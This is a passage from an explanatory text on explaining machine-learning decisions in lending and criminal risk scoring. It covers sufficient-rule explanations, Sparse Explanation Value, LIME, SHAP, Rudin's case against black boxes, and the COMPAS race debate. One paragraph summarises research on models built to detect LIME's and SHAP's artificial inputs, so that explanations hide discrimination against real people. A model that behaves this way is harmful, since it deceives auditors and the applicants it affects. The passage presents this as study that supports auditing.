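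#### Why guaranteed explanations grow long

Ignatiev and colleagues explained small neural networks, with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features. Their explanations used 60.5 per cent of the features on average. On the 14-feature Australian credit data, explanations averaged 8.8 conditions and ranged from one condition to all 14, and an explanation with all 14 repeats the applicant's whole form. Searching for the shortest explanations reduced the average only from 58 to 53 per cent of the features on the nine datasets where the search finished within 30 minutes. By comparison, the consistent rules that Rudin and Shaposhnik found on the FICO data had about two conditions out of a possible 23.

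The difference arises because a guarantee must hold whatever values the omitted features take. If a model gives 1 point for each of 20 risk features and refuses anyone who reaches 10, a rule that guarantees refusal needs ten conditions, even if fewer would be enough to fit the past cases. Applicants close to the cut-off have the fewest points to spare. P3 was approved with 3 points, and any further risk feature would get him refused, so a rule that guarantees his approval must include three of his four features.

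Shih and colleagues found similar lengths for a classifier that predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes. Its explanations used 9 to 13 votes, and one Republican's record had 30 explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data, explained the same man's classification with only 3 to 5 votes, and suggested that neural networks may generalise better. But explanation length depends on the function each model learned, so a short explanation could equally mean that a network relies heavily on a few votes.

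The guarantee also covers people who cannot exist, such as someone whose oldest account is younger than the average of all her accounts. If the only exceptions to a short rule are people like that, the extra conditions in a longer explanation make no difference for real applicants. A lender can try to avoid this by narrowing the range of inputs. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), for example, defines an explanation over a lower and an upper limit for each feature. Tighter limits can make it easier to leave conditions out, and never harder, but the guarantee then doesn't cover applicants outside them. Separate limits on each feature would also still allow the impossible combination of account ages.

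### Estimating precision by sampling

Anchors, a method introduced by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, estimates how often a rule holds instead of proving that it always does. An anchor is a set of the applicant's values that makes the same decision very likely when the other values change. The rule's precision is the share of these altered inputs that get the same decision. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a probabilistic version of their own explanations, which always have a precision of 1.

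The method starts from an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time. In each round it tries adding each of several randomly chosen conditions to the rules it has kept, estimates the precision of every new rule by running the model on altered inputs, and keeps the best few. To find the best rules with few samples, it treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem and samples more for rules that are hard to tell apart than for rules that are obviously bad.

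A lender can draw unlimited samples, so its estimate of a rule's precision can be very exact, but the estimate depends on how the method fills in the other features. For the rule "short credit history, refuse", the precision is 0.75 if all eight combinations of the other features are equally likely. If we take the records of P1 to P7 and give everyone a short history, the model refuses six of the seven, so the precision is 0.86. Among the real applicants before P8 who had short histories, the precision was 1. Only a sample of the real people who will apply next would give the exception rate that a new applicant faces.

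Sampling also misses rare exceptions. If one altered input in 1,000 reverses the decision, 100 samples will contain no exception about 90 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable if the lender claims only that its rule has high precision, but not if it tells Ana "we refuse everyone like you".

### Testing and repairing a rule with counterfactuals

Searching for exceptions directly can find them faster than random sampling. In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, Geng, Schleich and Suciu use a program that looks for counterfactuals, altered versions of the applicant that get the opposite decision. They hold the rule's conditions fixed and let the program change everything else. Any counterfactual it finds is an exception to the rule, and the features it changed show how to repair the rule.

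For Ana, we can start with a rule that has no conditions. The program finds that ordinary credit use would get her the loan, so the rule must include high credit use. With credit use held high, the program finds that a long history and few inquiries together would also get her the loan, so the rule must also require either a short history or many inquiries. The next search finds no way to an approval under either version, and these are the two sufficient rules from the start of this section.

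This works because of a duality theorem, which states that every counterfactual must break at least one condition in every sufficient rule. Otherwise the counterfactual would satisfy the rule and still get the opposite decision. The 2022 survey describes a matching result for abductive explanations, which are exactly the minimal sets of features that include at least one feature from every minimal set whose change could reverse the decision.

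Geng and colleagues built two versions of the method. One combines the repairs with a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates candidate rules at random. The other always extends the shortest candidate. They generated 10,000 explanations for each dataset except the Yelp reviews, for which they generated 100. The last two columns show the share of rules for which a final search still found an exception.

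| Data | Model | Genetic search with repair | Shortest-first repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | decision tree | 0% | 0% |
| US census incomes | decision tree | 0% | 0% |
| FICO | two-layer neural network | 9% | 1% |
| Yelp reviews | ten-layer neural network | 16% | 23% |

The older methods did much worse. On the census data, 97.4 per cent of the rules from a set-cover search had an exception somewhere among all possible inputs, and Geng and colleagues report about 87 per cent for Anchors. They also created 1,000 classifiers, each made of a single rule, and tested whether each method could recover that rule, which both repair methods always did. When the hidden rule had six conditions, only 7.8 per cent of the rules from Anchors and 1.3 per cent from set cover were sufficient.

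A rule fails this test if a single conceivable person contradicts it, even one who may never apply, so the 97.4 per cent is not an error rate for real applicants. The set-cover rules fit the past record, as their designers intended.

The results for the repair methods also call for some caution, because Geng and colleagues used the same counterfactual program, GeCo, to build the rules and to test them. GeCo does not try every input, so it can miss exceptions to a rule. In the table, some rules passed during construction but failed in the final search, which Geng and colleagues attribute to GeCo's instability. For the two decision trees, they could have avoided this doubt by checking each rule against every path, which is exact and fast.

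Their method, like any proof of sufficiency, also assumes that the model stays the same. A higher cut-off can make a sufficient rule false, as it can a globally consistent rule.

### Proofs for larger networks

Solvers slow down quickly as models grow. For networks that distinguished two handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, Ignatiev and colleagues needed about 53 seconds per explanation. The explanations included 64 per cent of the pixels on average. None of their searches for a shortest explanation finished within an hour.

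Researchers have recently tried to avoid exact calculation where an approximation is enough. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first explains a smaller, simplified network, built so that any explanation sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If the simplification is so crude that the explanation is too long, the method can refine the simplified network and try again.

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) calculate limits on the network's output instead of solving for it exactly. If the lower limit on an applicant's risk stays above the cut-off when certain features vary freely, the explanation can safely leave those features out. The method can discard many features at once, so its result doesn't depend on the order in which it tries them. They report shorter explanations and faster runs than the earlier method VERIX+ on medium-sized and large networks.

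Such limits can be wider than the true range of values. For example, if a network calculates x − x for some x between 0 and 1, treating the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Loose limits never produce a false guarantee, but they can make the method keep conditions that an exact check would drop. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore also measure how far an explanation could be, at worst, from a minimal one.

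## The fewest features that account for a decision

Guaranteed explanations grow long because they must hold for any values of the omitted features. They can be much shorter if each omitted feature may change to only one other value, taken from a typical case of the opposite decision.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, use this idea to count the features that account for a single decision. Researchers usually measure sparsity for a whole model, such as by the number of features it uses. But a model with dozens of features might refuse someone a large loan because of just one, her lack of credit history, if that outweighs everything in her favour. Conversely, a model with only three features might refuse only people who have a problem on all three, so no single feature accounts for a refusal.

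The group calls the number of features needed for one person the Sparse Explanation Value, or SEV. A low value means high decision sparsity.

### Between the applicant and a reference case

The calculation needs a reference case r that the model decides differently from the applicant x. For each feature we can use either the applicant's value or the reference's, which gives 2ᵖ combinations for p features. If bⱼ is 1 when feature j keeps the applicant's value and 0 when it takes the reference's, the combined person z has the values

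zⱼ = bⱼxⱼ + (1 − bⱼ)rⱼ.

These combinations are the corners of a hypercube, a cube with one dimension per feature. The applicant and the reference sit at opposite corners, and moving along an edge changes one feature. There are two ways to count:

- SEV− starts at the applicant and is the smallest number of features that must move to the reference's values before the decision flips.
- SEV+ starts at the reference and is the smallest number of the applicant's values that must be added before the model makes the applicant's decision.

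Suppose the invented lender compares Ana with P7, who has no risk features. Neither has a recent delinquency, so only three features can change, and the eight corners of a cube can represent every combination of them.

| Ana's features that remain | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| credit use, history, inquiries | 6 | refused |
| credit use, history | 5 | refused |
| credit use, inquiries | 4 | refused |
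| history, inquiries | 3 | approved |
| credit use | 3 | approved |
| history | 2 | approved |
| inquiries | 1 | approved |
| none | 0 | approved |

Changing only Ana's credit use to P7's value lowers her score from 6 points to 3, so her SEV− is 1. Giving P7 any one of Ana's risk features isn't enough to get P7 refused. It takes her credit use plus either her history or her inquiries, so her SEV+ is 2.

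The values change if the lender compares her with a different approved applicant.

| Reference | SEV− | Features | SEV+ | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P7 | 1 | credit use | 2 | credit use, plus history or inquiries |
| P3 | 2 | history and inquiries | 1 | history or inquiries |
| P5 | 1 | credit use | 1 | credit use or history |
| P8 | 1 | credit use | 1 | credit use |

P3 already has high credit use and 3 points, one short of a refusal. Adding either of Ana's other two risk features would get him refused, but she would have to lose both to get the same decision as him.

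The two counts also vary differently with an applicant's risk. Nine of the sixteen possible combinations of the scoring features lead to refusal. With P7 as the reference, SEV− is 1 for seven of them and 2 for the two with the highest scores, 7 and 8 points. A high-risk applicant can have a higher SEV− than a borderline one because fixing one problem isn't enough. P6, with exactly 4 points, could get the loan by changing either credit use or inquiries, so his SEV− of 1 doesn't mean that one problem dominates. The example of the missing credit history fits SEV+ better, since the claim there is that one problem is enough for a refusal.

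We can find either value by testing each change alone, then every pair, and so on. With the 23 FICO features, trying all sets of up to three takes 2,047 runs of the model. We don't have to search if the model is additive. For SEV−, we sort the features by how many risk points each move would remove, then make the moves that remove the most points first until the score falls below the cut-off.

### Why the result is not advice

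An SEV− explanation lists changes that would reverse the decision, but it can fail as advice because SEV− counts features without considering how hard they are to change. Some examples from Sun and colleagues change a person's age or marital status. These may accurately describe what the model relied on, but they don't give the person anything to act on.

The reference value can also be further away than necessary. Suppose a FICO applicant has an External Risk Estimate of 33 and the reference has 75. The applicant would learn that an estimate of 75 reverses the decision, though 64 might have been enough. Someone looking for advice would want the smallest change that works, and might find three small changes easier than one large one, but SEV always selects the large one.

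Restricted SEV addresses part of this by holding some features fixed. If Ana's credit use had to stay the same, her SEV− against P7 would rise from 1 to 2, because she would need both a longer history and fewer inquiries. If her history also had to stay the same, no permitted change would get her the loan.

Such restrictions are better suited to advising applicants than to giving the reasons for a decision. If a lender holds age fixed, its explanation can't name age, even if age decided the case. American lenders must state the principal reasons for a refusal whether or not the applicant can do anything about them, so they should also calculate the value without restrictions.

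### Training a model to have low values

Sun and colleagues also train models so that fewer features account for each decision. Their more general algorithm, All-Opt, adds a penalty to the usual training objective. Let f be the predicted risk, with refusal above 0.5. For SEV−, the penalty for each refused person is

max(minⱼ f(x with feature j moved to the reference's value), 0.5).

Suppose that changing each of someone's three features separately to its reference value would give risks of 0.85, 0.72 and 0.61. The penalty is the smallest of these, 0.61, so training pushes that risk down. Once it falls to 0.5, one change is enough to reverse the decision, and further reductions no longer lower the penalty. A second penalty keeps the reference below the cut-off. The SEV+ version starts from the reference and pushes up the highest risk that can result from replacing one of its values with the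 person's.

The other algorithm, Vol-Opt, tries to shrink the volume of the feature space where it takes many features to account for a decision. For example, suppose two features add a and b risk points to the reference, where neither a nor b can be negative, and refusal requires a + b to reach c. SEV+ is 2 when a and b are each below c but their sum is at least c. These cases form a triangle with area c²/2. If training halves c, the distance between the reference and the cut-off, the triangle's area falls to a quarter of what it was.

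A reference just below the cut-off can make explanations shorter even when the applicants' problems are no more serious, because a minor problem can then be enough for a refusal.

#### What has to change in the model

For a fixed reference, SEV depends only on the model's decision at each corner of the hypercube. Training can therefore lower a person's SEV only by changing the decision for at least one combination of features. If no real applicant has that combination, the measured accuracy stays the same.

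For example, suppose that before P8 applies, the lender considers raising a short credit history from 2 points to 4. The decisions on Ana and P1 to P7 would stay the same. With P7 as the reference, SEV+ would fall from 2 to 1 for Ana, P1 and P4, because a short history alone would be enough for a refusal. But the altered model would refuse P8, who gets the loan under the original table. Ana's SEV− would also rise from 1 to 2, because she would have 8 points and no single change would bring her below 4. A lender that trains for a low value should therefore say whether it means SEV+ or SEV−, and check the new model on later applicants.

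#### Results on six datasets

Sun and colleagues tested their methods on FICO's home-equity data and on data about German credit applications, census incomes, reoffending, intensive care and hospital readmissions of people with diabetes. They conclude that many models already have low values without special training, and that their algorithms can lower them further without making the models less accurate.

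The second conclusion does not fit all their results, because the largest loss of accuracy in their tables is about 6 percentage points. For comparison, in the cross-validation of the FICO entry, the two-layer model was about 4 points more accurate than logistic regression on the original features. The six datasets also provide less evidence than they appear to, because two of the diabetes tables repeat the FICO figures.

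The paper shows the share of decisions with a value of 1 mostly in charts, but an average is enough for a lower bound. If a share s of decisions have a value of 1, the rest have at least 2, so

average ≥ s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − s, and therefore s ≥ 2 − average.

If accounting for a decision took 1.2 features on average, for instance, at least 80 per cent of decisions would need only one. An average of 2 or more would not guarantee that any decision needs only one.

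A high share is also weak evidence of how many features the model uses across all applicants. One feature could account for Ana's refusal and a different one for each of 20 other refusals, so a lender that wants a short points table still needs to limit the size of the model itself.

### Choosing a better reference

The original method usually builds its reference from people with the opposite outcome, using their average for each numerical feature and their most common value for each categorical feature. Three of the people in P1 to P7 were approved, and each risk feature appears in at most one of them, so this reference would look like P7.

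A small change in the group can change an applicant's SEV+. Once P8 joins, two of the four approved applicants have many inquiries. If the lender breaks the tie by giving the reference many inquiries, Ana's SEV+ falls from 2 to 1, because the reference already has 1 point and high credit use raises it to 4.

An average person may also be unlike anyone the lender has approved. In the invented points table, the average of several approved applicants always has a passing score, because averaging the features also averages the points. This isn't guaranteed with a black box, which could approve two groups of people and refuse someone halfway between them. If the average applicant is refused, the explanation has no opposite decision to compare with.

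*Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) gives three ways to vary the reference. The cluster-based version groups people who received the opposite decision and compares each applicant with the centre of the nearest group. A young applicant with little credit history might then be compared with approved people who are also young, which is more meaningful than a comparison with an average homeowner.

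A closer reference doesn't always give a shorter explanation. Among P1 to P7, P3 is the approved applicant nearest to Ana, 3 points away, while P7 is 6 points away. But her SEV− is 2 with P3 as the reference and 1 with P7. Similar people tend to be near the cut-off too, so each move toward them brings a smaller improvement.

The flexible version reduces this problem by letting the reference's own values change slightly, to make it a clearer case of the opposite decision. In the FICO points, an External Risk Estimate of 75 gets 0.269 and one of 76 gets −0.326. An applicant with an estimate of 33 has 1.799 points, so changing her estimate to 75 removes 1.530 points and changing it to 76 removes 2.125. A difference of one in the reference could therefore decide whether this feature alone accounts for the refusal. Flexibility helps find short explanations, but it also gives the lender another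 choice that can affect the result.

#### References in a decision tree

For a decision tree, the natural references are the end points with the opposite decision. A person must meet every condition on the path to reach an end point, so for each one we count the features on which she fails a condition. The tree-based value is the smallest of these counts.

The invented lender could write its points table as a tree that checks credit use, then history, delinquency and inquiries, and stops when the decision is certain. Ana reaches a refusal after two checks. One end point for approval requires ordinary credit use, a short history and no delinquency, and she fails only on credit use. Another requires high credit use, a long history, no delinquency and few inquiries, and she fails on history and inquiries. Her value is the smallest number of requirements she fails at any approval end point, which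 is 1.

This version doesn't require choosing a single typical person. The smallest count over all approving end points is also the fewest features that would have to change, to any values, for the applicant to get the loan, so it is the same for every tree that makes the same decisions, whatever the order of its questions. The explanation is also a sparse counterfactual, although the applicant may be unable to reach the new values.

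Sun, Wang and Rudin use this in a second training method, TOpt, which searches many decision trees with nearly the best accuracy and picks one with low values. With TOpt, the lender can limit the loss of training accuracy in advance by setting how close to the best accuracy a tree must be. For models trained by gradient methods, the researchers adapt All-Opt− to the new references.

#### Combinations that hardly anyone has

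Moving one feature at a time can create impossible applicants, like those that a guaranteed explanation has to cover. Suppose an applicant's accounts are 29 months old on average and her oldest is 49 months old. Moving only the average to a reference value of 80 months makes it higher than the age of her oldest account, which is impossible. The model will still produce a risk, and if that risk is low enough, the explanation will be that average account age alone accounts for the refusal.

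The credibility rule in *Improving Decision Sparsity* is meant to prevent this. The rule accepts a combination only if that combination is likely enough among people with the opposite decision. Otherwise, more features have to change. In the example, the age of the oldest account would probably have to change too, raising the value to 2, but the new combination would describe someone who could exist.

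An extreme form of the rule would accept only combinations that appear in the past record. Before P8 applies, this would change Ana's explanation from credit use to history and inquiries. Moving her credit use to P7's value gives a short history with many inquiries, which no past applicant has, and the nearest accepted combination is P3's, with high credit use alone. After P8 applies, her value goes back to 1 and the explanation names credit use again. A practical rule uses similar people to estimate how likely a combination is, but its result depends on that estimate and on the threshold the lender chooses.

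The follow-up tested these methods on seven datasets, adding one about which news headlines people share. Its main claim is that flexible references and attention to distance give sparser and more meaningful explanations for several kinds of model. "More meaningful" covers properties such as how close the reference is to the person and how likely a person with the altered features is. These are reasonable measures, though a refused applicant might judge an explanation differently. The exact size of the gains is somewhat uncertain because the percentages in one table contradict the averages beside them.

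### In what sense the explanation is faithful

Sun and colleagues describe their explanations as completely faithful. Every combination goes through the actual model, not a simplified copy that might disagree with it. So if the lender tells Ana "with P7's credit use and everything else unchanged, you would have got the loan", the statement is exactly true. A lender that has tried all smaller sets of changes can also prove that no shorter explanation exists for that reference. Both statements are as easy to check for a black box as for a points table.

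But neither statement describes how the model calculated the decision. When P3 is the reference, credit use can't change because he also has high credit use. It therefore can't appear in the explanation, although it earned Ana more points than any other feature. More generally, a lender can keep any feature out of the explanation by choosing a reference that matches the applicant on that feature. The lender should therefore choose its reference in advance and state it, as with the baseline for contributions.

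Several explanations can also tie for the fewest features, as sufficient rules can. When P6 is compared with P7, either credit use or inquiries alone explains P6's refusal, and the lender could list both with little extra effort.

An SEV+ explanation sometimes also guarantees the same decision for other people who share the feature values it lists. With P7 as the reference, Ana's two shortest SEV+ explanations are the same as her two sufficient rules, because P7 has the most favourable value on every feature. For monotonic models, comparing her with him therefore also tests sufficiency. With P3 as the reference, "short history" has an SEV+ of 1, but it does not guarantee the same decision for an applicant with a short history and ordinary credit use.

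### Going beyond one reference

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) gives an algorithm for finding the shortest sufficient explanation, one that doesn't rely on a single comparison, in neural additive models. These models add up the outputs of small neural networks, each of which may use several features, so they can include interactions of any order.

The algorithm merges terms until no two groups interact. If credit use interacts with history, and history with inquiries, all three features go into one group. The score then has the form

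b + G₁(features in group 1) + G₂(features in group 2) + …,

and the algorithm can work out how far each group could move the score if the explanation left out some of its features. It finds a shortest explanation after a number of refinement rounds that grows only linearly. The restriction is that every group must be small. A model with many overlapping pairs could end up with all its features in one group, and merging would then bring no benefit. The FICO entry's model is a favourable case, because its subscales are already small and separate.

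The resulting explanation needs no reference case but can be much longer than an SEV explanation. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) seeks a compromise by judging an explanation over a distribution of people. The explanation is a list of weights w, at most k of them nonzero. It groups the applicant x with everyone whose features give the same weighted sum, w·z = w·x. The explanation's error is the expected difference between the model's outputs for x and for a random member z of that group.

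If only credit use has weight, Ana's group contains everyone with high credit use. That is five of the eight people (Ana and P1 to P7), and the lender refused four of them. If history also has weight, the group shrinks to Ana and P1, and the error is zero. A weighted sum can also describe groups that a simple rule can't. For instance, equal weights on history and delinquency group Ana with everyone who has exactly one of those two problems.

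The search needs only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, so it works on a black box. But it requires choosing a distribution instead of a reference case.

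## Explanations fitted to a model after the fact

A weighted list of features can describe a black box across a whole population, or only in the neighbourhood of one person. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, takes the local approach. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, describe the basic idea, which is to question the black box about people who resemble the applicant and fit a simple model to the answers. In its usual form the procedure has five steps:

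1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's form by changing some features at random.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original form.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs.
5. Report the coefficients as the importance of the features.

### How the neighbourhood changes a LIME explanation

Suppose we treat the invented lender as a black box and use LIME to explain why it refused Ana, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. The four scoring features allow only sixteen copies, so we can use all of them instead of a random sample. We divide a copy's weight by a constant for each feature changed. A feature's coefficient is then the weighted share of refusals among the copies that have the feature, minus the weighted share among the copies that don't.

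| Weight of a copy | High credit use | Short history | Delinquency | Many inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal for all copies | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| divided by 4 per changed feature | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| divided by 9 per changed feature | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

All three rows are exact fits to the same model. With equal weights, Ana's short history looks three times as important as her inquiries, but with the steepest weights the two look almost equally important. If the neighbourhood shrinks further, the coefficient for credit use approaches 1 and the others approach 0, because credit use is the only feature that would get her the loan if changed alone. The equal-weight row isn't local, since every applicant would get the same coefficients.

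The cut-off for refusal causes these differences. If LIME were fitted to the points instead of the decision, every row would be 3, 2, 2, 1 at any neighbourhood width, because a linear model fits a sum of points perfectly. A real black box is rarely that simple, so the person running LIME has to choose a width, and no width is correct for every purpose. The narrowest fit may also lead readers to infer the false rule "high credit use, refuse", which conflicts with past cases. Rudin and Shaposhnik criticise local approximations for this kind of conflict.

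With more features there are too many copies to try them all, so we have to sample them at random, which adds noise. If we drew 100 of Ana's copies with equal weights, each coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.05. Short history and delinquency have the same true coefficient, so their order would be random and could reverse in a second run. With 5,000 copies the standard error would fall below 0.01, but we would still have to choose the width.

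Random changes also produce descriptions of people who cannot exist. LIME fits its explanation partly to the black box's outputs for these descriptions, although nobody trained or tested the black box on anything like them.

### How sampling estimates Shapley values

SHAP computes Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could change from baseline values to the applicant's. The 23 FICO features form too many sets to evaluate all of them, so most versions of SHAP use a sample of them.

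One approach draws a random order of the features and a random person from the baseline group. It changes that person's features into the applicant's one at a time, in that order, records how much the output moves at each step, and averages each feature's changes over many draws. In each draw, the steps add up to the full difference between the two people's outputs, so the averages also add up correctly, even after very few draws. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the individual values are accurate.

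For example, the exact Shapley values for Ana's refusal, measured against an applicant with no risk features, are 2/3 for credit use and 1/6 each for history and inquiries. Estimating them from 100 random feature orders gives a standard error of about 0.04 for history. Estimates of 0.20 for history and 0.13 for inquiries would not be unusual, and a lender that reported them would rank history above inquiries even though the two are tied.

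Kernel SHAP, the approach that works on any black box, turns the task into a regression like LIME's. It draws sets of features, estimates the average output v(S) when the features in a set S keep the applicant's values, and fits one number per feature so that the numbers for the features in S add up to roughly v(S) minus the baseline output. The weight of a set with |S| of the n features is

(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)],

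where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Sets that contain almost none or almost all of the features get the largest weights. The fit must also match the total difference between the applicant and the baseline. With these weights and every possible set, the regression gives exactly the Shapley values, which is the reason for using them.

For Ana's three risk features, all six partial sets have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but it doesn't fit well. It predicts 2/3 for high credit use alone and 1/3 for a short history with many inquiries, while the true value is 0 in both cases because the lender approves the person. No three numbers can reproduce this refusal just by being added, so even a perfect calculation leaves a gap between the explanation and the model.

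### Tests of LIME and SHAP before 2025

LIME and SHAP explain Ana's refusal differently. The narrowest LIME fit gives credit use all the importance, the widest makes history clearly more important than inquiries, and SHAP makes history and inquiries equally important. Krishna and colleagues found that such conflicts are common when they compared six post-hoc methods on tables, text and images in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They checked whether the methods chose the same top features, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Practitioners they interviewed had met the problem in their own work and had no principled way to resolve it.

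Two explanation methods can disagree without either having failed, because they may measure different things. Slack and colleagues showed a clearer failure in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built models that detect the artificial inputs LIME and SHAP generate. The models discriminated against real people by a sensitive feature such as race but followed a harmless rule on the artificial inputs, and the explanations mostly described the harmless rule.

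The invented lender shows why this is possible. Adding renting to its four scoring features gives 32 possible forms, and the seven past applicants account for at most seven of them. A dishonest lender could refuse all renters whose forms look realistic and apply the published points table to the rest. The decisions on most of LIME's altered copies would then follow the table. An auditor would do better to examine decisions about real applicants, or to restrict the copies to realistic ones.

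Attributions can mislead even when the model was not designed to deceive. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, methods such as SHAP can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the output responds to a feature. Their result covers methods whose attributions sum to the output and combine linearly when models are added together.

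Suppose a lender's risk score depends only on the length of someone's credit history, and an applicant with 20 months of history has a risk 10 percentage points above average. The Shapley value of her history is 10 points, whatever the model predicts for other lengths. Waiting another month could lower her risk under one model and raise it under another, but both models give the same explanation, so she can't use it to decide whether to wait. A points table that fixes the direction of each feature's effect avoids this problem. With a black box, the user can run the model at 21 months, an approach the theorem's proof also suggests for questions this specific.

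### Rudin's argument for replacing black boxes

A lender could avoid these problems by using a model that doesn't need a fitted explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for this wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. Some of the argument's five premises are stronger than others.

She first denies that a more accurate model must always be less interpretable. Where the features are already meaningful, she finds little difference in performance between complex and simple models, and being able to read a model helps its builders improve the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, but reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had arisen. Correcting these improved accuracy much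 more. The newer credit benchmarks don't refute her view, because they left out carefully built additive models. But she claims only that a trade-off isn't inevitable, so a lender still has to check whether there is one in its own data.

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model's calculation completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. She adds that if an explanation agrees with the model for 90 per cent of people, we can't trust it for anyone, because we don't know who belongs to the other 10 per cent.

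This argument works against explanations meant to imitate the model, such as a small tree fitted to a neural network's predictions, but it doesn't apply to statements such as "with ordinary credit use you would have got the loan", which a lender can check on the model itself. Rudin objects to this second kind separately, pointing out that the smallest change that reverses a decision can differ from person to person, and that such explanations don't help anyone combine the model with outside information.

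An explanation may also agree with the model but omit too much. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image a network relied on. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the image the network used but not how it used it. Similarly, a bare reason for a credit decision, such as "length of credit history", names a factor without explaining how the model used it.

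The fourth premise concerns facts the model doesn't have. A loan officer might learn that all of Ana's inquiries came from comparing offers for a single loan. With the points table, the officer can remove 1 point and see that her score of 5 still means refusal. With a black box, the officer has no obvious amount to subtract. Courts have the same difficulty with COMPAS, the commercial risk score for defendants. According to Rudin, it ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this. They could learn it from a list of the inputs, but the list wouldn't show how far to adjust the score.

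Lastly, complicated models are more likely to go wrong in use. Rudin says COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and that if clerks mistyped 1 per cent of the entries, more than half of the forms would contain an error. With 130 entries, 73 per cent would. But equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 questionnaire items describe a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score. The published structure of each risk score suggests about 28 inputs. At the same error rate, roughly a quarter of forms would contain an error, which is still many more than for a model with three or four inputs.

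Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more skill and computing time to build. She thinks the larger obstacle is commercial, since companies that charge for each prediction have little reason to publish a simple formula. She proposes banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. As a milder alternative, she suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black-box model to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

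The ban would depend on what counts as equal performance. On the FICO data, the two-layer model matched XGBoost, so the case would be easy. If a black box ranked 14 more pairs in 1,000 correctly, the case would be harder, because a regulator would have to decide whether that gain justified the loss of a readable formula. The reporting duty would not require this decision, and it would produce the comparisons that are missing from current benchmarks.

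### Race and the COMPAS score

Rudin also uses the example, from her paper with Shaposhnik, of an explanation that mentions race although the model it describes has no information about race. She again criticises the news organisation ProPublica, which she believes made this mistake about COMPAS.

Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the following two years. The score correctly predicted the outcome for 59 per cent of white defendants and 63 per cent of black defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, however, it had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk, according to figures quoted in mathbabe's *ProPublica report recidivism risk models are racist* (2016).

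ProPublica also ran a regression that controlled for criminal history, later offences, age and gender. In it, black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score for future crime of any kind, and 77 per cent more likely to get one for violent crime.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS and was later renamed equivant, denied in its *Response to ProPublica* that the tool was racially biased. It argued that a higher-risk rating meant the same thing for black and white people. ProPublica agreed with the underlying figure, that about 60 per cent of the people rated higher risk in each group went on to commit new crimes. Researchers Anthony Flores, Chris Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel analysed the same data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to CJI, the justice-research institute where Bechtel worked.

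These findings are compatible. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60 per cent of those rated high risk reoffend and 30 per cent of those rated low risk do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 60 | 30 |
| of whom reoffend | 36 | 18 |
| Rated low risk | 40 | 70 |
| of whom reoffend | 12 | 21 |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 46% | 20% |

The ratings mean the same in both groups, yet people in group A who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to have been rated high risk. This happens because more people in group A reoffend. It isn't evidence that the model uses race, though someone can reasonably call it unfair. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that a model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

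The regression is the part of ProPublica's case that resembles a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin and colleagues object that it assumed a straight-line effect of age. In an invented example with four people, a model uses only age and gives a score of 4 at age 20, 1 at age 40 and 0 at age 60. One group contains a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old, and the other contains two 40-year-olds. Both groups have an average age of 40, but their average scores are 2 and 1. A regression that assumes a straight-line effect of age would therefore estimate that belonging to the first group adds 1 point, although the model doesn't use group membership. Replacing the straight line with a few broad age bands can cause the same kind of error.

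To find out how COMPAS uses age, Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores against age and studied the lowest score at each age. The people with these lowest scores should have no criminal history, so age alone should explain their scores. The lowest score for general reoffending fell by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year until 50 and by 0.021 a year after that. The company's documentation describes a weighted sum in which age has a constant weight, which would have produced a straight line. After subtracting the observed curve from the scores, the researchers found that the remaining score did not necessarily depend on race.

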